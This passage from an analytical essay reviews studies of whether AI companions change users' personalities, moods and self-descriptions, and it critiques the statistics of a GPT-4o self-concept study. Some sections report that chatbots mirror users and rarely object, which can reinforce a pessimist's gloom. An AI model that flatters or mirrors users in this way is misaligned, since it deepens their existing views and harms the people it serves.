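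Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole. If there were no real influence, three or more of six independent tests would be significant at the 5% level only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence is less clear on which traits companions can change. The effect on openness is clearly larger than the effects on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, but the gap between conscientiousness and extraversion could easily be due to chance.

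Shan and Zölitz argue that students adopt the traits that help them pass exams. The three traits that spread were also the ones that predicted academic success. Students with more competitive groupmates scored 0.075 standard deviations higher in the exam, and those with more conscientious groupmates scored 0.052 higher. These results add to the evidence from the trait scores, which are self-ratings and can shift without any change in behaviour. But they don't prove that students' personalities changed, since hard-working groupmates may just explain the material better.

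In follow-up surveys one to four years after the experiment, the effects on conscientiousness and competitiveness were still visible, while the effect on openness seemed to have faded. A passing wish to fit in with the group wouldn't last that long. Perhaps some students kept in touch with their groupmates, or had formed habits they could keep up without the group.

Attending university seems to have changed the students more than their groupmates did. Over the semester, average conscientiousness fell by about 0.19 standard deviations and average agreeableness by 0.22. Shan and Zölitz kept this decline out of their estimates of groupmates' influence by comparing students whose groupmates differed.

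### Friends

Friends may influence each other more than assigned groupmates do, but they choose each other, so they may have been alike already. Selection is especially hard to separate from influence in the case of extraversion, because outgoing people make friends more easily and having many friends may make someone more outgoing. *The Co-Development of extraversion and friendships* (Van Zalk, Nestler and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the two as developing together and looks for the mechanisms in whole networks of friends. Following a network over time shows whether two people were alike before they became friends, but it doesn't rule out shared surroundings, such as a drama club, as the reason they grew more alike afterward.

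According to *Co-Development of Personality and Friendships Across the Lifespan*, a review of long-term studies, friends have a moderate influence on each other's personality in adolescence and a small to negligible one from young adulthood onwards. Selection is strongest in young adulthood, so similarity between friends in their twenties is particularly poor evidence of influence. The review also makes the modest effects in the Swiss study groups less surprising, since those students were mostly between 18 and 22.

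### Coworkers

Research on coworkers is mostly about mood. The clearest test is an experiment by the management researcher Sigal Barsade, who planted an actor in groups of business students. As she explains in Psychology Today's *Faster than a speeding text* (2014), the students played department heads on a salary committee. Each had to win a raise for one employee while making the best use of the company's limited budget. The actor played another committee member, who was either cheerfully enthusiastic, serenely warm, hostile and irritable, or depressed and sluggish.

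Barsade (2002) found that the students caught the actor's mood, based on both their own reports and outside observers' ratings. Unpleasant moods were no more contagious than pleasant ones, and energetic moods no more than quiet ones. Groups that caught a pleasant mood cooperated better, had less conflict and thought they had done better at the task. Because the actor's mood was scripted, selection and shared surroundings cannot explain the result. But the experiment covered a single meeting, and a trained actor probably shows a mood more plainly and steadily than most colleagues.

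Block and Burnett Heyes distinguish automatic mimicry from more deliberate ways of catching a mood. In automatic mimicry, a person unconsciously copies someone else's expression and can come to feel some of the emotion it expresses. The more deliberate processes involve inference and talk. For example, a person who hears a colleague complain about the new manager may conclude that there is something to be upset about.

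Moods also move together in real teams, where researchers have less control. In *Catching moods and hitting runs*, Totterdell (2000) had the players of two professional cricket teams rate their mood and performance on pocket computers three times a day during a four-day match. Players tended to be happier, and to think they were playing better, when their teammates were happier. According to Barsade's summary, the link remained after Totterdell accounted for how the match was going. Moods were also related within teams of nurses and accountants, even after researchers accounted for shared work problems. Another study found similar convergence in meetings of 70 very different work groups.

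These adjustments remove only the effects of shared circumstances that researchers measured. Adjusting for the state of a cricket match, for example, can miss a dropped catch that annoys all eleven players without changing the score. Similarly, a patient's death can upset a whole team of nurses at once without being captured by a study's measures.

In *Affect networks*, Totterdell, Wall and colleagues mapped who worked with whom among 259 employees. Job-related feelings were more alike within groups of people who interacted at work. Part of this similarity depended on direct ties, as contagion would predict. It also depended on structural equivalence, which means that two people have similar ties to others. For example, two clerks who report to the same bad-tempered supervisor are structurally equivalent, and both may dread work even if they never speak to each other.

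None of these studies tested whether colleagues' personality traits converge, and long-term evidence on that question is scarce at best. Such evidence would be difficult to collect because a job makes similar demands on everyone who does it. If everyone in an accounts department becomes more careful over five years, the likely cause is the work rather than their influence on each other. A convincing study would need an employer that randomly assigns new recruits to teams and measures their traits before they start, much as Shan and Zölitz did with students.

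### How quickly moods, habits and traits change

A mood can spread within one meeting, as it did on Barsade's salary committee, but Block and Burnett Heyes note that moods typically last only hours to days. An AI companion could keep someone's mood raised or lowered for a year only if it kept influencing that mood or if the repeated moods changed the person's usual emotional level.

There is little sign that moods caught from roommates or classmates add up to lasting change. Students who share a room must catch each other's moods many times in a year, yet Eisenberg and colleagues found no spread of happiness and at most small effects on anxiety and depression. In the Swiss study groups, neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to low mood and worry, did not move towards the groupmates' level over a semester. Brooding may be an exception. Haeffel and Hames detected a change after three months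 and estimated about the same effect after six, so any influence between the roommates had probably occurred by the first follow-up.

Traits changed slightly over a semester, and nobody measured them in between. Having groupmates one standard deviation above average had an effect on openness of about d = 0.12. Judging by Wright and colleagues' figures, the average Big Five score changes by roughly that much in six years of adult life. The groups met mainly to work, and the traits that changed were related to work and ideas. Companions who mostly talk about their feelings might influence different traits. Roommates had far more opportunity for such talk, but they completed questionnaires about depression and mood rather than the Big Five.

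## What size and speed of change to expect from an AI companion

Therapists and coaches try to change how people think, feel and behave, which spouses and roommates rarely do. Their results therefore suggest a rough ceiling on how much an AI companion might change someone without anyone intending it.

### Therapy as a benchmark

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that tracked personality traits during an intervention, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about d = 0.37, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 64th. Judging by Wright and colleagues' figures, the average Big Five score takes nearly two decades of adult life to change that much. In the intervention studies, emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most, followed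 by extraversion. The type of therapy made little difference.

The change also came quickly. The psychologist Brent Roberts writes in his own account of the analysis that most of the change happened in the first month and that it levelled off after three months. He calls this the most surprising finding, because no existing theory of personality predicted such speed.

One objection is that therapy may only relieve a temporary state. A depressed woman may describe herself as anxious and withdrawn, then answer differently once the depression clears, even though her underlying traits never changed. Few of the studies measured both depression and traits, so Roberts and his colleagues couldn't test this directly. But they found that treated groups changed more than control groups, that people who weren't in distress also changed, and that the changes lasted well over a year after therapy ended.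 Roberts considers none of these tests decisive on its own.

The studies were also small, with 91 participants on average. A study of that size with two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or more. If researchers were more likely to publish positive results, the pooled figure of 0.37 is too high.

*Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* describes another meta-analysis, which found very high retest correlations for personality traits in clinical samples. These correlations suggest that treatment changes little, but they don't detect a change that all patients share, so the two meta-analyses' findings can both be true, and both fit a moderate change. "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert," Roberts told the University of Illinois.

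### A coaching app from before ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to change personality with a chatbot is older than today's language models. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app called PEACH on 1,523 people. Each participant chose a trait to increase or decrease. For three months, a simple chatbot contacted them twice a day with short lessons, tasks, feedback and encouragement. The most popular goals were to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted.

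Participants who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves d = 0.52 higher on it by the end of the coaching, and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners saw less change. Their ratings rose by 0.35 for people who wanted an increase and fell by 0.22 for people who wanted a decrease, though the fall was not statistically significant. The changes in both kinds of rating were still present three months later.

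Participants were randomly assigned to start using the app at once or join a waiting list, but the wait lasted only one month. During that month, people using the app changed more than people on the list. The remaining two months had no untreated group, so part of the final 0.52 could be regression to the mean. This is a real possibility because people chose to change traits on which they had unusually low or high scores. For example, those who wanted to become more extraverted started 0.77 standard deviations below the other participants in extraversion.

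Most participants also dropped out. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that only 36.2% completed the questionnaire at the end of the three months. If the people who left hadn't changed at all, a gain of 0.52 among those who stayed would average out to about 0.19 across everyone who started.

Olaru and colleagues also found that the narrower parts of each trait changed unevenly. Among people who wanted to be more extraverted, self-rated sociability rose by 0.89, but assertiveness and energy hardly changed. Among those who wanted to be more conscientious, productiveness rose by 0.64 and organisation by 0.42, but responsibility did not change. Perhaps going to a party or tidying a desk is easier to practise than being responsible. In this smaller sample, few of the changes in observers' ratings were significant. One significant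 change was that observers rated the would-be extraverts as more assertive, although these participants' own ratings of their assertiveness had hardly changed.

Practice seems to matter more than the wish to change. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted to increase a trait tended to do so. Training them to make concrete if-then plans ("if I'm in a queue, I'll talk to the person next to me") helped, but the other training method tested did not. Hudson and colleagues (2018) later separated planning from doing, and found that traits changed when people carried out the new behaviour.

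### Coaching by language models

Trials with large language models have had narrower goals. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Half of their 400 participants spent 12 minutes talking with GPT-4.1, which explained the idea, asked them to apply it to given situations and then asked for their own examples. The other half talked to the same model about health care or firefighters, or argued with it about cats and dogs.

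On a scale from 1 to 7, humility rose by 0.19 points more in the first group than in the second, and the difference was the same two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten report this as an effect size of 0.46, but that figure appears to divide by the spread of people's *changes*, which is much narrower than the spread of their scores. With the spread between people, as in the definition of d used so far, the effect is smaller:

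d = 0.187 / 0.763 = 0.25

That is still a large difference for 12 minutes. But the measure was a questionnaire with items such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and someone who has just explained at length why humility is good will find it easier to agree. Because the difference lasted two weeks, it was probably more than politeness towards the researchers, but it may be a change in how people see themselves rather than in how they argue.

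Exercise coaching has produced a similar gap between what people think and what they do. *Bloom* (2025) tested a fitness app with a language-model coach that asks about goals, offers praise and empathy, and proposes weekly workout plans (Stanford University, 2026). Participants with the coach received better plans and found the support more personal, and interviews suggested that it affected their mindset about exercise. But there was no immediate difference in behaviour. The researchers think one might appear later, but testing that would take a longer study.

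A 2025 trial measured Big Five traits, but it used human coaches. In *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, people who had an app and regular video or phone coaching became more conscientious over 12 weeks (d = 0.93), while their neuroticism didn't change. Only 44 people finished the study, so the effect size is very uncertain. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) still lists trials with active control groups, ratings by other people, behavioural measures and long follow-ups among the field's priorities.

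### How an AI differs from a human companion

An AI companion doesn't share a home with its user, and a recession or a noisy street doesn't affect it the way it would affect a spouse. If a user and a chatbot grow more alike, shared surroundings are therefore a less likely explanation than they are for married couples. But a chatbot also lacks some of the ways people change each other. A tidy flatmate may make someone tidier by complaining about the dishes, and a sociable wife may bring her husband along to parties, whereas a chatbot can only recommend them.

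An AI companion is also always available. Someone who chats for half an hour a day reaches 24 hours of conversation within seven weeks, while a patient with an hour of therapy a week takes 24 weeks. More hours may not bring more change, though, since therapy patients changed little after the third month. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or to the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and others had no information about the person. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalisation did. People who feel close to a chatbot are not necessarily changed by it, but among Quinn's roommates, one person's depressive symptoms were linked to the other's only in pairs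 who felt close.

Coaches try to make people aware of the difference between how they are and how they would like to be, which was one of the principles behind PEACH. Chatbots, however, rarely object to what their users say. A companion that approves of everything gives its user little reason to act differently, and may even strengthen the user's existing habits.

Unlike a human companion, one AI model talks to millions of people. A talkative husband may make his wife more outgoing and a quiet one may do the opposite, so across the whole population such influences largely cancel out. The influence of a chatbot that pulls everybody in the same direction would not. Suppose it raises a trait by d = 0.1 in ten million users. None of their friends would notice, but the number of users scoring more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 228,000 to 287,000. Users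 would also become more alike. If each of them moved a tenth of the way towards the same AI, the spread between them would shrink by a tenth.

### Who moves when a user and an AI grow more alike

When two people converge, either or both may have changed. The same is true of a person and a chatbot, but the chatbot can change much faster. Suppose a user scores 3.0 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, an AI's replies come across as 4.5, and over some months the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.75 between people, the user may have changed by d = 0.4 or not at all:

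| What happened | User afterwards | AI afterwards | Change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stayed the same | 3.3 | 4.5 | d = 0.4 |
| Both moved equally | 3.15 | 4.35 | d = 0.2 |
| The AI mirrored the user | 3.0 | 4.2 | None |

Some of the convergence between a user and a chatbot may come from the chatbot. Its underlying model normally stays the same while people use it, but the model writes each reply in response to the conversation so far, and its manner can change a great deal within a single chat.

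*Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) measured this with simulated conversations. One language model, GPT-4o mini, played a user with an exaggerated personality, such as "Chronically Cynical". Another played a helper, such as a customer service agent, with no instructions about its own personality. Both answered a Big Five questionnaire, exchanged ten messages each, and answered it again with the conversation in view. The study repeated this 1,000 times with each of seven chatbots.

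The chatbots shifted towards their users. Averaged across models, the correlation between the user's score and the chatbot's shift on the same trait was .38 for agreeableness, .34 for conscientiousness, .31 for extraversion and .27 for imagination (the study's term for openness). The correlation was weakest for emotional stability. In a longer test with one model, most of the shift happened in the first few exchanges. Telling a chatbot not to imitate the user made no significant difference.

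Besides copying some of the user's traits, chatbots became more agreeable when the user was less emotionally stable (a correlation of −.30). An anxious person's companion might therefore grow gentler as the person gets more upset, which may be comforting but doesn't make the two more alike.

The simulations can't show how much of the gap between its personality and the user's a chatbot closes, because a correlation of .38 could go with large or small shifts. The simulated users didn't shift towards the chatbots' starting personalities, but they were language models told to play a part, so this can't show that people are harder to change than chatbots. Xing and colleagues also found similar patterns in 600 real conversations with ChatGPT, including a correlation of .38 for extraversion. But the same model rated the user's personality and answered the chatbot's questionnaire from the same transcript,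 so a lively conversation could have raised both scores.

If today's companions behave in a similar way, much of any growing likeness between users and their chatbots will come from the chatbots changing to match the users. This mirroring can still harm users. A pessimist whose companion becomes more pessimistic loses a cheerful influence and may become surer of their gloomy outlook. A study that measured only convergence would miss this harm, because the user's pessimism score might stay the same when it would otherwise have improved.

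### Reasons to expect lasting change, and reasons not to

*How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Mayer, 2025) argues that AI is likely to change people in several ways. Some people use it as a coach, while others use it for company and may spend less time with people as a result. Workers who hand tasks to AI may produce more but lose some of their own skills, and talking to an AI may change how people see themselves.

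Only some of these changes would make users more like their AI. A man who spends his evenings with a cheerful, talkative chatbot instead of his friends may become less outgoing, because he gets less practice with people. Mayer's argument is therefore a good reason to measure other changes as well as convergence. But it is a theoretical account that draws partly on earlier technologies, and although it describes plausible ways for users to change, it doesn't show how large the changes will be.

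There is some evidence about how short-lived experiences become lasting ones. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) followed 165 adults through an eight-week course on handling stress and dealing with other people. Participants who reported reacting more calmly from week to week also came to describe themselves as more emotionally stable in general. Extraversion changed in both the weekly reports and the general self-descriptions, but the researchers found no such link between the two. Older people changed as much as younger ones.

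One reason to doubt that AI companions cause lasting change is that personality traits are stable. In Mahjabin and Baten's control group, scores before and after an irrelevant chat correlated at .90. In *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, Jackson and Wright (2024) propose that lasting change comes from four things. Roughly, someone must be ready to change (preconditions), something must prompt new behaviour (triggers), something must reward it (reinforcers), and the person must come to see it as part of who they are (integrators). They also describe forces that hold personality in place. A chatbot can praise users and help them think about themselves, but their jobs, families and daily routines will mostly stay the same and keep requiring the same behaviour.

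Results for human pairs also suggest a small effect, since spouses don't grow more alike in personality over decades and groupmates change each other only a little. The disagreement is about whether a year with an AI companion is more like therapy or having another friend. For most users, it is probably more like having a friend, because they don't choose a trait to work on and nobody gives them homework.

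### A forecast for one year

The forecast below is for an adult who starts talking to an AI companion most days about ordinary personal matters but doesn't use it as a coach. It compares the person after a year with how they would have been without the companion. The numbers are rough, but they show which assumptions matter.

Self-concept comes first because the best figures on peer influence are self-ratings. The calculation needs four assumptions:

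- **Pull.** For each standard deviation by which the AI's apparent trait differs from the user's, the user's self-description moves by 0.12. This is the effect of Swiss groupmates on openness, the trait that spread most.
- **Gap.** The AI comes across as 1.5 standard deviations higher on the trait than the user. For an average user, that means an AI that seems more agreeable, say, than 93% of people.
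- **Mirroring.** The AI closes a third of the gap by adapting to the user. Xing and colleagues' results make some mirroring likely, but the fraction is a guess.
- **Levelling off.** Change stops after the first few months, as it did in therapy, so the effect after a year is no larger than after a semester.

The expected change is then:

d = 0.12 × 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.12

If the pull is 0.04, roughly the average for all five traits in the Swiss groups, and the AI closes two thirds of the gap, the lower estimate is d = 0.02. A reasonable upper estimate is 0.25, the effect of the dialogue on intellectual humility, since a companion with no particular aim is unlikely to change a typical user more than a conversation designed to change one trait. But a year allows far more repetition than 12 minutes, so 0.25 isn't a strict limit. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through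 Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on self-descriptions, though not over a year.

Traits should change less than self-descriptions. In the PEACH trial, the changes that friends and family saw were 67% as large as the self-rated changes for people who wanted to increase a trait, and 38% as large for those who wanted to decrease one. If half of a change in self-description reflects a change other people could notice, the forecast for traits is d = 0.06, with a range from 0.01 to about 0.13. Even that may be too high, because PEACH users practised new behaviour, which most companion users don't do.

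The forecast for mood, meaning a person's usual emotional level, is zero change on average, with a range from −0.2 to 0.2 that is partly a judgement. Comfort from the companion could raise mood, and less time with other people could lower it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, found no overall effect of the type of chatbot or conversation. However, even a comparison of one half of the sample with the other could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or more, and since everyone used a chatbot, the trial didn't test chatbots against no chatbot. A 12-month study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) suggests some harm, but its participants chose how much to use chatbots, so chatbot use may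 not be the cause.

| After one year | Forecast (d) | Average user moves from the 50th percentile to | Range (d) | Range in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mood | 0 | 50th | −0.2 to 0.2 | 42nd to 58th |
| Self-concept | 0.12 | 55th | 0.02 to 0.25 | 51st to 60th |
| Personality traits | 0.06 | 52nd | 0.01 to 0.13 | 50th to 55th |

A trait change of 0.06 would equal about three years of ordinary change in the average Big Five score. It would still be far too small to detect in any one user.

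The forecast depends most on how strongly the AI influences its user's personality. If it had no more influence than a spouse seems to have, the change would be close to zero. The forecast also assumes that the change levels off after one semester. If it continued at the same pace for a second, the forecast change in self-concept would double to 0.24. Most of the evidence on speed comes from therapy, which ends, whereas a companion can repeat the same encouragement for years.

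Some users could change considerably more than the adult in this forecast. Friends seem to influence each other's personality more in adolescence than in adulthood, so a 15-year-old may be easier to influence. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in becoming more outgoing, and then goes out and talks to people, is closer to a PEACH participant than to an ordinary companion user. That person's self-rating could change by about 0.5 within three months, and friends may notice part of the change.

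## One conversation: self-descriptions after talking to a person or to GPT-4o

Self-descriptions are the easiest part of the one-year forecast to test, because a researcher needs only a conversation and a questionnaire before and after it. Psychologists first tried this with people talking to each other, and Li and colleagues then used the same design with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. Both teams reported that people described themselves more like their conversation partner afterward. But neither experiment originally included a control group that filled in the questionnaire twice without a conversation in between, and critics soon showed that this omission mattered.

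### Conversations in groups of four

Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024), in *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, put 96 people into groups of four. Each person talked for ten minutes with each of the other three in their group, for a total of 144 conversations. Participants rated themselves on 60 traits at least a day before their first conversation, and again afterwards.

Partners' self-ratings tended to be more alike after talking than before, an effect the researchers call inter-self alignment. Pairs who aligned more also enjoyed their conversation more and were more eager to talk again, but only if both partners' ratings had shifted.

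People may enjoy a conversation because it leads them to see themselves more similarly. It is just as possible that enjoying the conversation causes the similarity, since two people who have had a good time may both leave feeling cheerful and generous, and rate themselves accordingly.

### Why ratings converge without a conversation

Suppose two people's true ratings of their own patience are 60 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the noise in each person's answer has a standard deviation of 15 points, the error in the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √2 × 15, or about 21. A gap counts as positive whichever person scores higher, so on average errors make it look wider than it is:

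average of |10 + error| ≈ 18.8 points

The second time, both people have already thought about the question, so they answer more consistently. If the standard deviation of their errors falls to 10, the average measured gap falls to about 14.0. The two seem to have moved almost 5 points closer together, although neither has changed.

Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) raised this objection to the original study in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*. They simulated pairs of people whose true self-ratings never changed. Alignment still appeared when the second ratings were less noisy than the first and the two people's ratings were positively correlated. The second condition usually holds, because most people call themselves loyal rather than whiny. The original researchers confirmed to Izuma and Kakinuma that their data met both conditions.

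Izuma and Kakinuma also ran two online studies in which participants had no conversations. Participants rated the same 60 traits several times, with about ten minutes of arithmetic in between, and again a week later. In the first study, they rated themselves. Their answers grew steadier over the first day and noisier again after the week, and the self-ratings of people who had never met converged. In the second study, participants rated how positive each word was, and those ratings converged too. When the researchers compared one group's self-ratings with the other group's word ratings, these also "aligned", which no theory about conversation could explain.

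The alignment in these studies was smaller than in the original study, where the average score was 6.77. Izuma and Kakinuma suspect that a ten-minute break let people remember and repeat their answers, which would hide part of the artefact.

The original researchers accepted the point and collected the missing comparison data. In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* (Welker, Wheatley and Meyer, 2025), 64 people rated themselves twice, at least 24 hours apart, without an arranged conversation. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of people who had talked. The difference was d = 0.54 over all conversations and d = 0.28 after the first one.

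The smaller figure is fairer because the control group rated themselves only twice, while people in the conversation study did so again after later conversations. Izuma and Kakinuma found that ratings get steadier with each repetition. The reported averages imply that the control group's alignment was about 1.6, roughly a quarter of the original effect over all conversations and nearly two fifths of the effect after the first.

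The comparison wasn't randomised either, because the researchers recruited the control group afterwards.

Izuma later supervised a student thesis on the dispute, 森﨑's *自己間整合における会話要因の検証* ("Testing the role of conversation in inter-self alignment"). It pooled three existing datasets and adjusted for how far apart each pair started and which team ran the study. People who had talked still aligned significantly more than people who had not. This result is somewhat more credible because it comes from the critic's own group. But only one of the three datasets involved conversations, so the thesis only reanalyzes the same evidence.

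A conversation between two people therefore probably brings their self-descriptions slightly closer, though by less than the first paper suggested. Part of this change may come from both people moving towards the average self-description, which would make them more alike even if neither had adopted anything from the other. After one conversation, people had moved closer to that average (d = 0.35), and more so than the control group. The reply also leaves the link with enjoyment in doubt, and Izuma and Kakinuma say the researchers should re-examine it against a proper control group.

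### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

Li and colleagues recruited 110 American adults through a paid online platform, and 92 completed the study. The researchers randomly gave each participant a list of either personal topics, such as a treasured memory or an accomplishment they were proud of, or impersonal ones, such as gardening tips or the colonisation of Mars. Participants chatted by text for between 5 and 15 minutes, nine on average. Just before and just after the chat, they rated themselves on 12 flattering traits (such as cheerful, loyal and organised) and 8 unflattering ones (such as cranky, stingy and vain).

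The researchers gave GPT-4o no particular personality and told it only to chat about the user's topic in short, natural sentences. To get its trait profile, they had it rate itself on the same 20 traits 100 times and averaged the ratings. The users' impressions of the chatbot matched this profile closely, with a correlation of .954 across the traits.

The distance between a user and the AI is the sum of the gaps on all 20 traits, with each trait scored from 0 to 1:

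D = |user₁ − AI₁| + |user₂ − AI₂| + … + |user₂₀ − AI₂₀|

The researchers obtained the AI's profile, a fixed set of numbers, outside the conversations. A chatbot that mirrors its user therefore can't shrink this distance, so any real change must come from the user.

| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | d | Change per trait, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.188 | 3.832 | −0.216 | 1.8 |
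| Impersonal | 4.545 | 4.384 | −0.094 | 0.8 |

Only the change on personal topics was statistically significant. The last column is the change in distance divided by 20 traits (0.356 / 20 = 0.0178, or about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale). The paper also gives a d of 0.51 for all participants together, but that figure, like Mahjabin and Baten's, is the average change divided by the spread of people's changes.

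Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. This is unsurprising, because a shift of 1.8 points, even if real, would be too small for most people to notice.

Longer chats were associated with more alignment (r = .245), with chat length accounting for about 6% of the differences between people. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so someone who liked the chatbot may have stayed longer and also come away in a better mood. Li and colleagues don't claim that longer chats caused the greater alignment.

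### Could steadier ratings explain it?

No group skipped the chat, so the objection to the original human study applies here too. Li and colleagues answer that people's second ratings should be steadier whatever they talked about. They argue that noise can't explain the alignment, since only the personal-topic group aligned significantly.

This answer is weaker than it sounds because the impersonal group also changed, by 45% as much as the other group. That change was not significant after a correction for six comparisons, but without the correction its p-value would have been just under .05. The experiment does show that the two groups differed, by about 1.0 point per trait (p = .026). The other 0.8 points of the larger change could come from anything the groups had in common, such as answering the same questions twice.

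Even the difference between the groups doesn't quite rule out noise, because talking about one's own life for nine minutes may make the next self-ratings steadier than talking about Mars would.

Still, a fall in noise probably explains only a small part of the change. A participant's two ratings of the same trait differed by only 7.8 points on average, about what errors with a standard deviation of 8 points before the chat and 6 after it would produce. Against a fixed AI profile, that fall in noise would shrink the average gap by roughly 0.4 points per trait, well short of 1.8.

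### A pull towards the AI or a more flattering self-portrait

GPT-4o describes itself very favorably, for example as very trustworthy and hardly ever jealous. People describe themselves in much the same way, only less extremely. Before anyone had chatted, the participants' average ratings already correlated at .93 with GPT-4o's across the 20 traits. So if a pleasant chat leads people to rate themselves more favorably, their ratings will move closer to GPT-4o's even if they haven't picked up any of its personality.

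The two explanations predict the same change on 16 of the 20 traits. Ratings on all eight unflattering traits fell, by 3.8 points on average, and GPT-4o scored lower than the participants on every one, so either explanation could account for the drop. The predictions differ only on the four flattering traits where the participants had started above GPT-4o (the last four rows of the table). A pull towards the AI should lower these ratings, while a flattering drift should raise them.

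| Trait (0 to 100) | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cheerful | 78.5 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two of the four traits rose and two fell. Together they dropped by about half a point, while the other eight flattering traits rose by 1.9. This is slight evidence of a pull. But people had already rated themselves highly on these four, so they had less room to go up. Most of the changes are also too small to mean much.

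A better check is to compare people who rate themselves above GPT-4o's score with people who rate themselves below it. GPT-4o's score for whininess is 11. Suppose Rosa rates herself 40 and Mark rates himself 5. If self-ratings moved towards GPT-4o's score, Rosa's would fall and Mark's would rise. If people drifted towards more flattering self-descriptions, both ratings would fall, and Mark's would move further from GPT-4o's.

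The published averages allow a rough version of this check. The participants' average profile moved 19% of the way towards GPT-4o's. If the chat had pulled each person 19% of the way, the typical person's distance from the AI should have shrunk by about 17%, allowing for noise. It shrank by only 6%. If everyone had shifted by the same amount on a given trait, wherever they started, the typical distance should have shrunk by about 5%, and slightly less noisy second ratings could easily explain the remaining difference.

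These figures fit a general drift better than a pull toward the AI. But the calculation assumes that ratings follow bell curves, and it combines both sets of topics, so there may still have been some pull among people who discussed personal matters. Li and colleagues could settle this question with the data they have by looking separately at participants whose ratings started out beyond the AI's.

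People might rate themselves more kindly after a chat for several reasons. They may just be in a better mood, and "cranky" and "enthusiastic" nearly describe moods. The personal topics alone may also have this effect. Someone who has spent nine minutes discussing their proudest accomplishment and the things they are grateful for might feel just as good after writing the answers in a diary.

Praise is another possible explanation. In *Effects of depressive symptoms on neuronal processing of social evaluative feedback*, a laboratory study with about 60 participants, people raised their self-ratings a great deal after others rated them more favorably than they had rated themselves (d = 2.0, compared with feedback that matched their own view). They lowered their self-ratings much less after harsher feedback (d = 0.7).

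Li and colleagues searched all 1,919 turns of conversation and found about a dozen that mentioned any of the 20 traits, so explicit compliments on those traits can't explain the result. But a keyword search misses approval that doesn't name one of them. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), an essay on chatbots and self-knowledge, gives the example of someone who tells Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about a difficult day at work and is told they were brave to have an uncomfortable conversation. The person might not have seen the day that way on their own, and "brave" isn't one of the 20 traits.

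The most direct way to separate these explanations is to change the AI's personality and see whether users' self-ratings follow. If people also rated themselves as less cranky after talking to a cranky chatbot, that would rule out a pull toward the chatbot's personality. Li and colleagues used the same GPT-4o for everyone, and they acknowledge that participants may have aligned with a general idea of what AI is like. Changing a model's personality takes little more than a new prompt. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) did this to see whether people respond better to an AI that resembles them, and found that shared opinions mattered much more than a shared personality. But it was designed to test the appeal of similarity, not whether users come to describe themselves differently.

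As in the human study, Li and colleagues found that participants who had moved closer to GPT-4o's profile enjoyed the chat more. Using a statistical model, they traced this link to two steps: these participants judged the AI's traits more accurately, and they felt more strongly that they and the AI saw things the same way. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting after the chat, and they rated the AI on the same 20 traits they had just used for themselves. Anyone in a good mood could have rated the conversation, the chatbot and themselves favorably.

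### Did the users become more alike?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the 46 people who had discussed personal topics became more alike. They compared all 1,035 possible pairs of these people and found that the average distance within a pair fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 1.3 points per trait. The result (t = −10.0) looks like overwhelming evidence.

It isn't, because the test treats the 1,035 pairs as independent, when they come from only 46 people and each person belongs to 45 pairs. If one man sees himself as more ordinary after the chat, 45 distances can shrink at once, and the test counts them as 45 separate pieces of evidence. In the least favourable case, where the change in each pair is the sum of two personal changes, the same data would give a t of about −1.5, which is not significant. The true value lies between that and the reported t, and it can't be worked out from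 the published averages.

Noise also matters more here than in the comparison with the AI, because both people in a pair make errors. The fall in noise assumed above, from 8 points to 6, would bring the average pair about 0.7 points closer on each trait, half the change Li and colleagues found. A drift that raises everyone's self-ratings equally wouldn't make people more alike. It is therefore still unclear whether GPT-4o narrows the range of ways people see themselves.

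### What twelve conversations would do

Suppose that the whole shift on personal topics is real and that each further conversation adds as much again. The gap would then close completely after

4.188 / 0.356 ≈ 12 conversations

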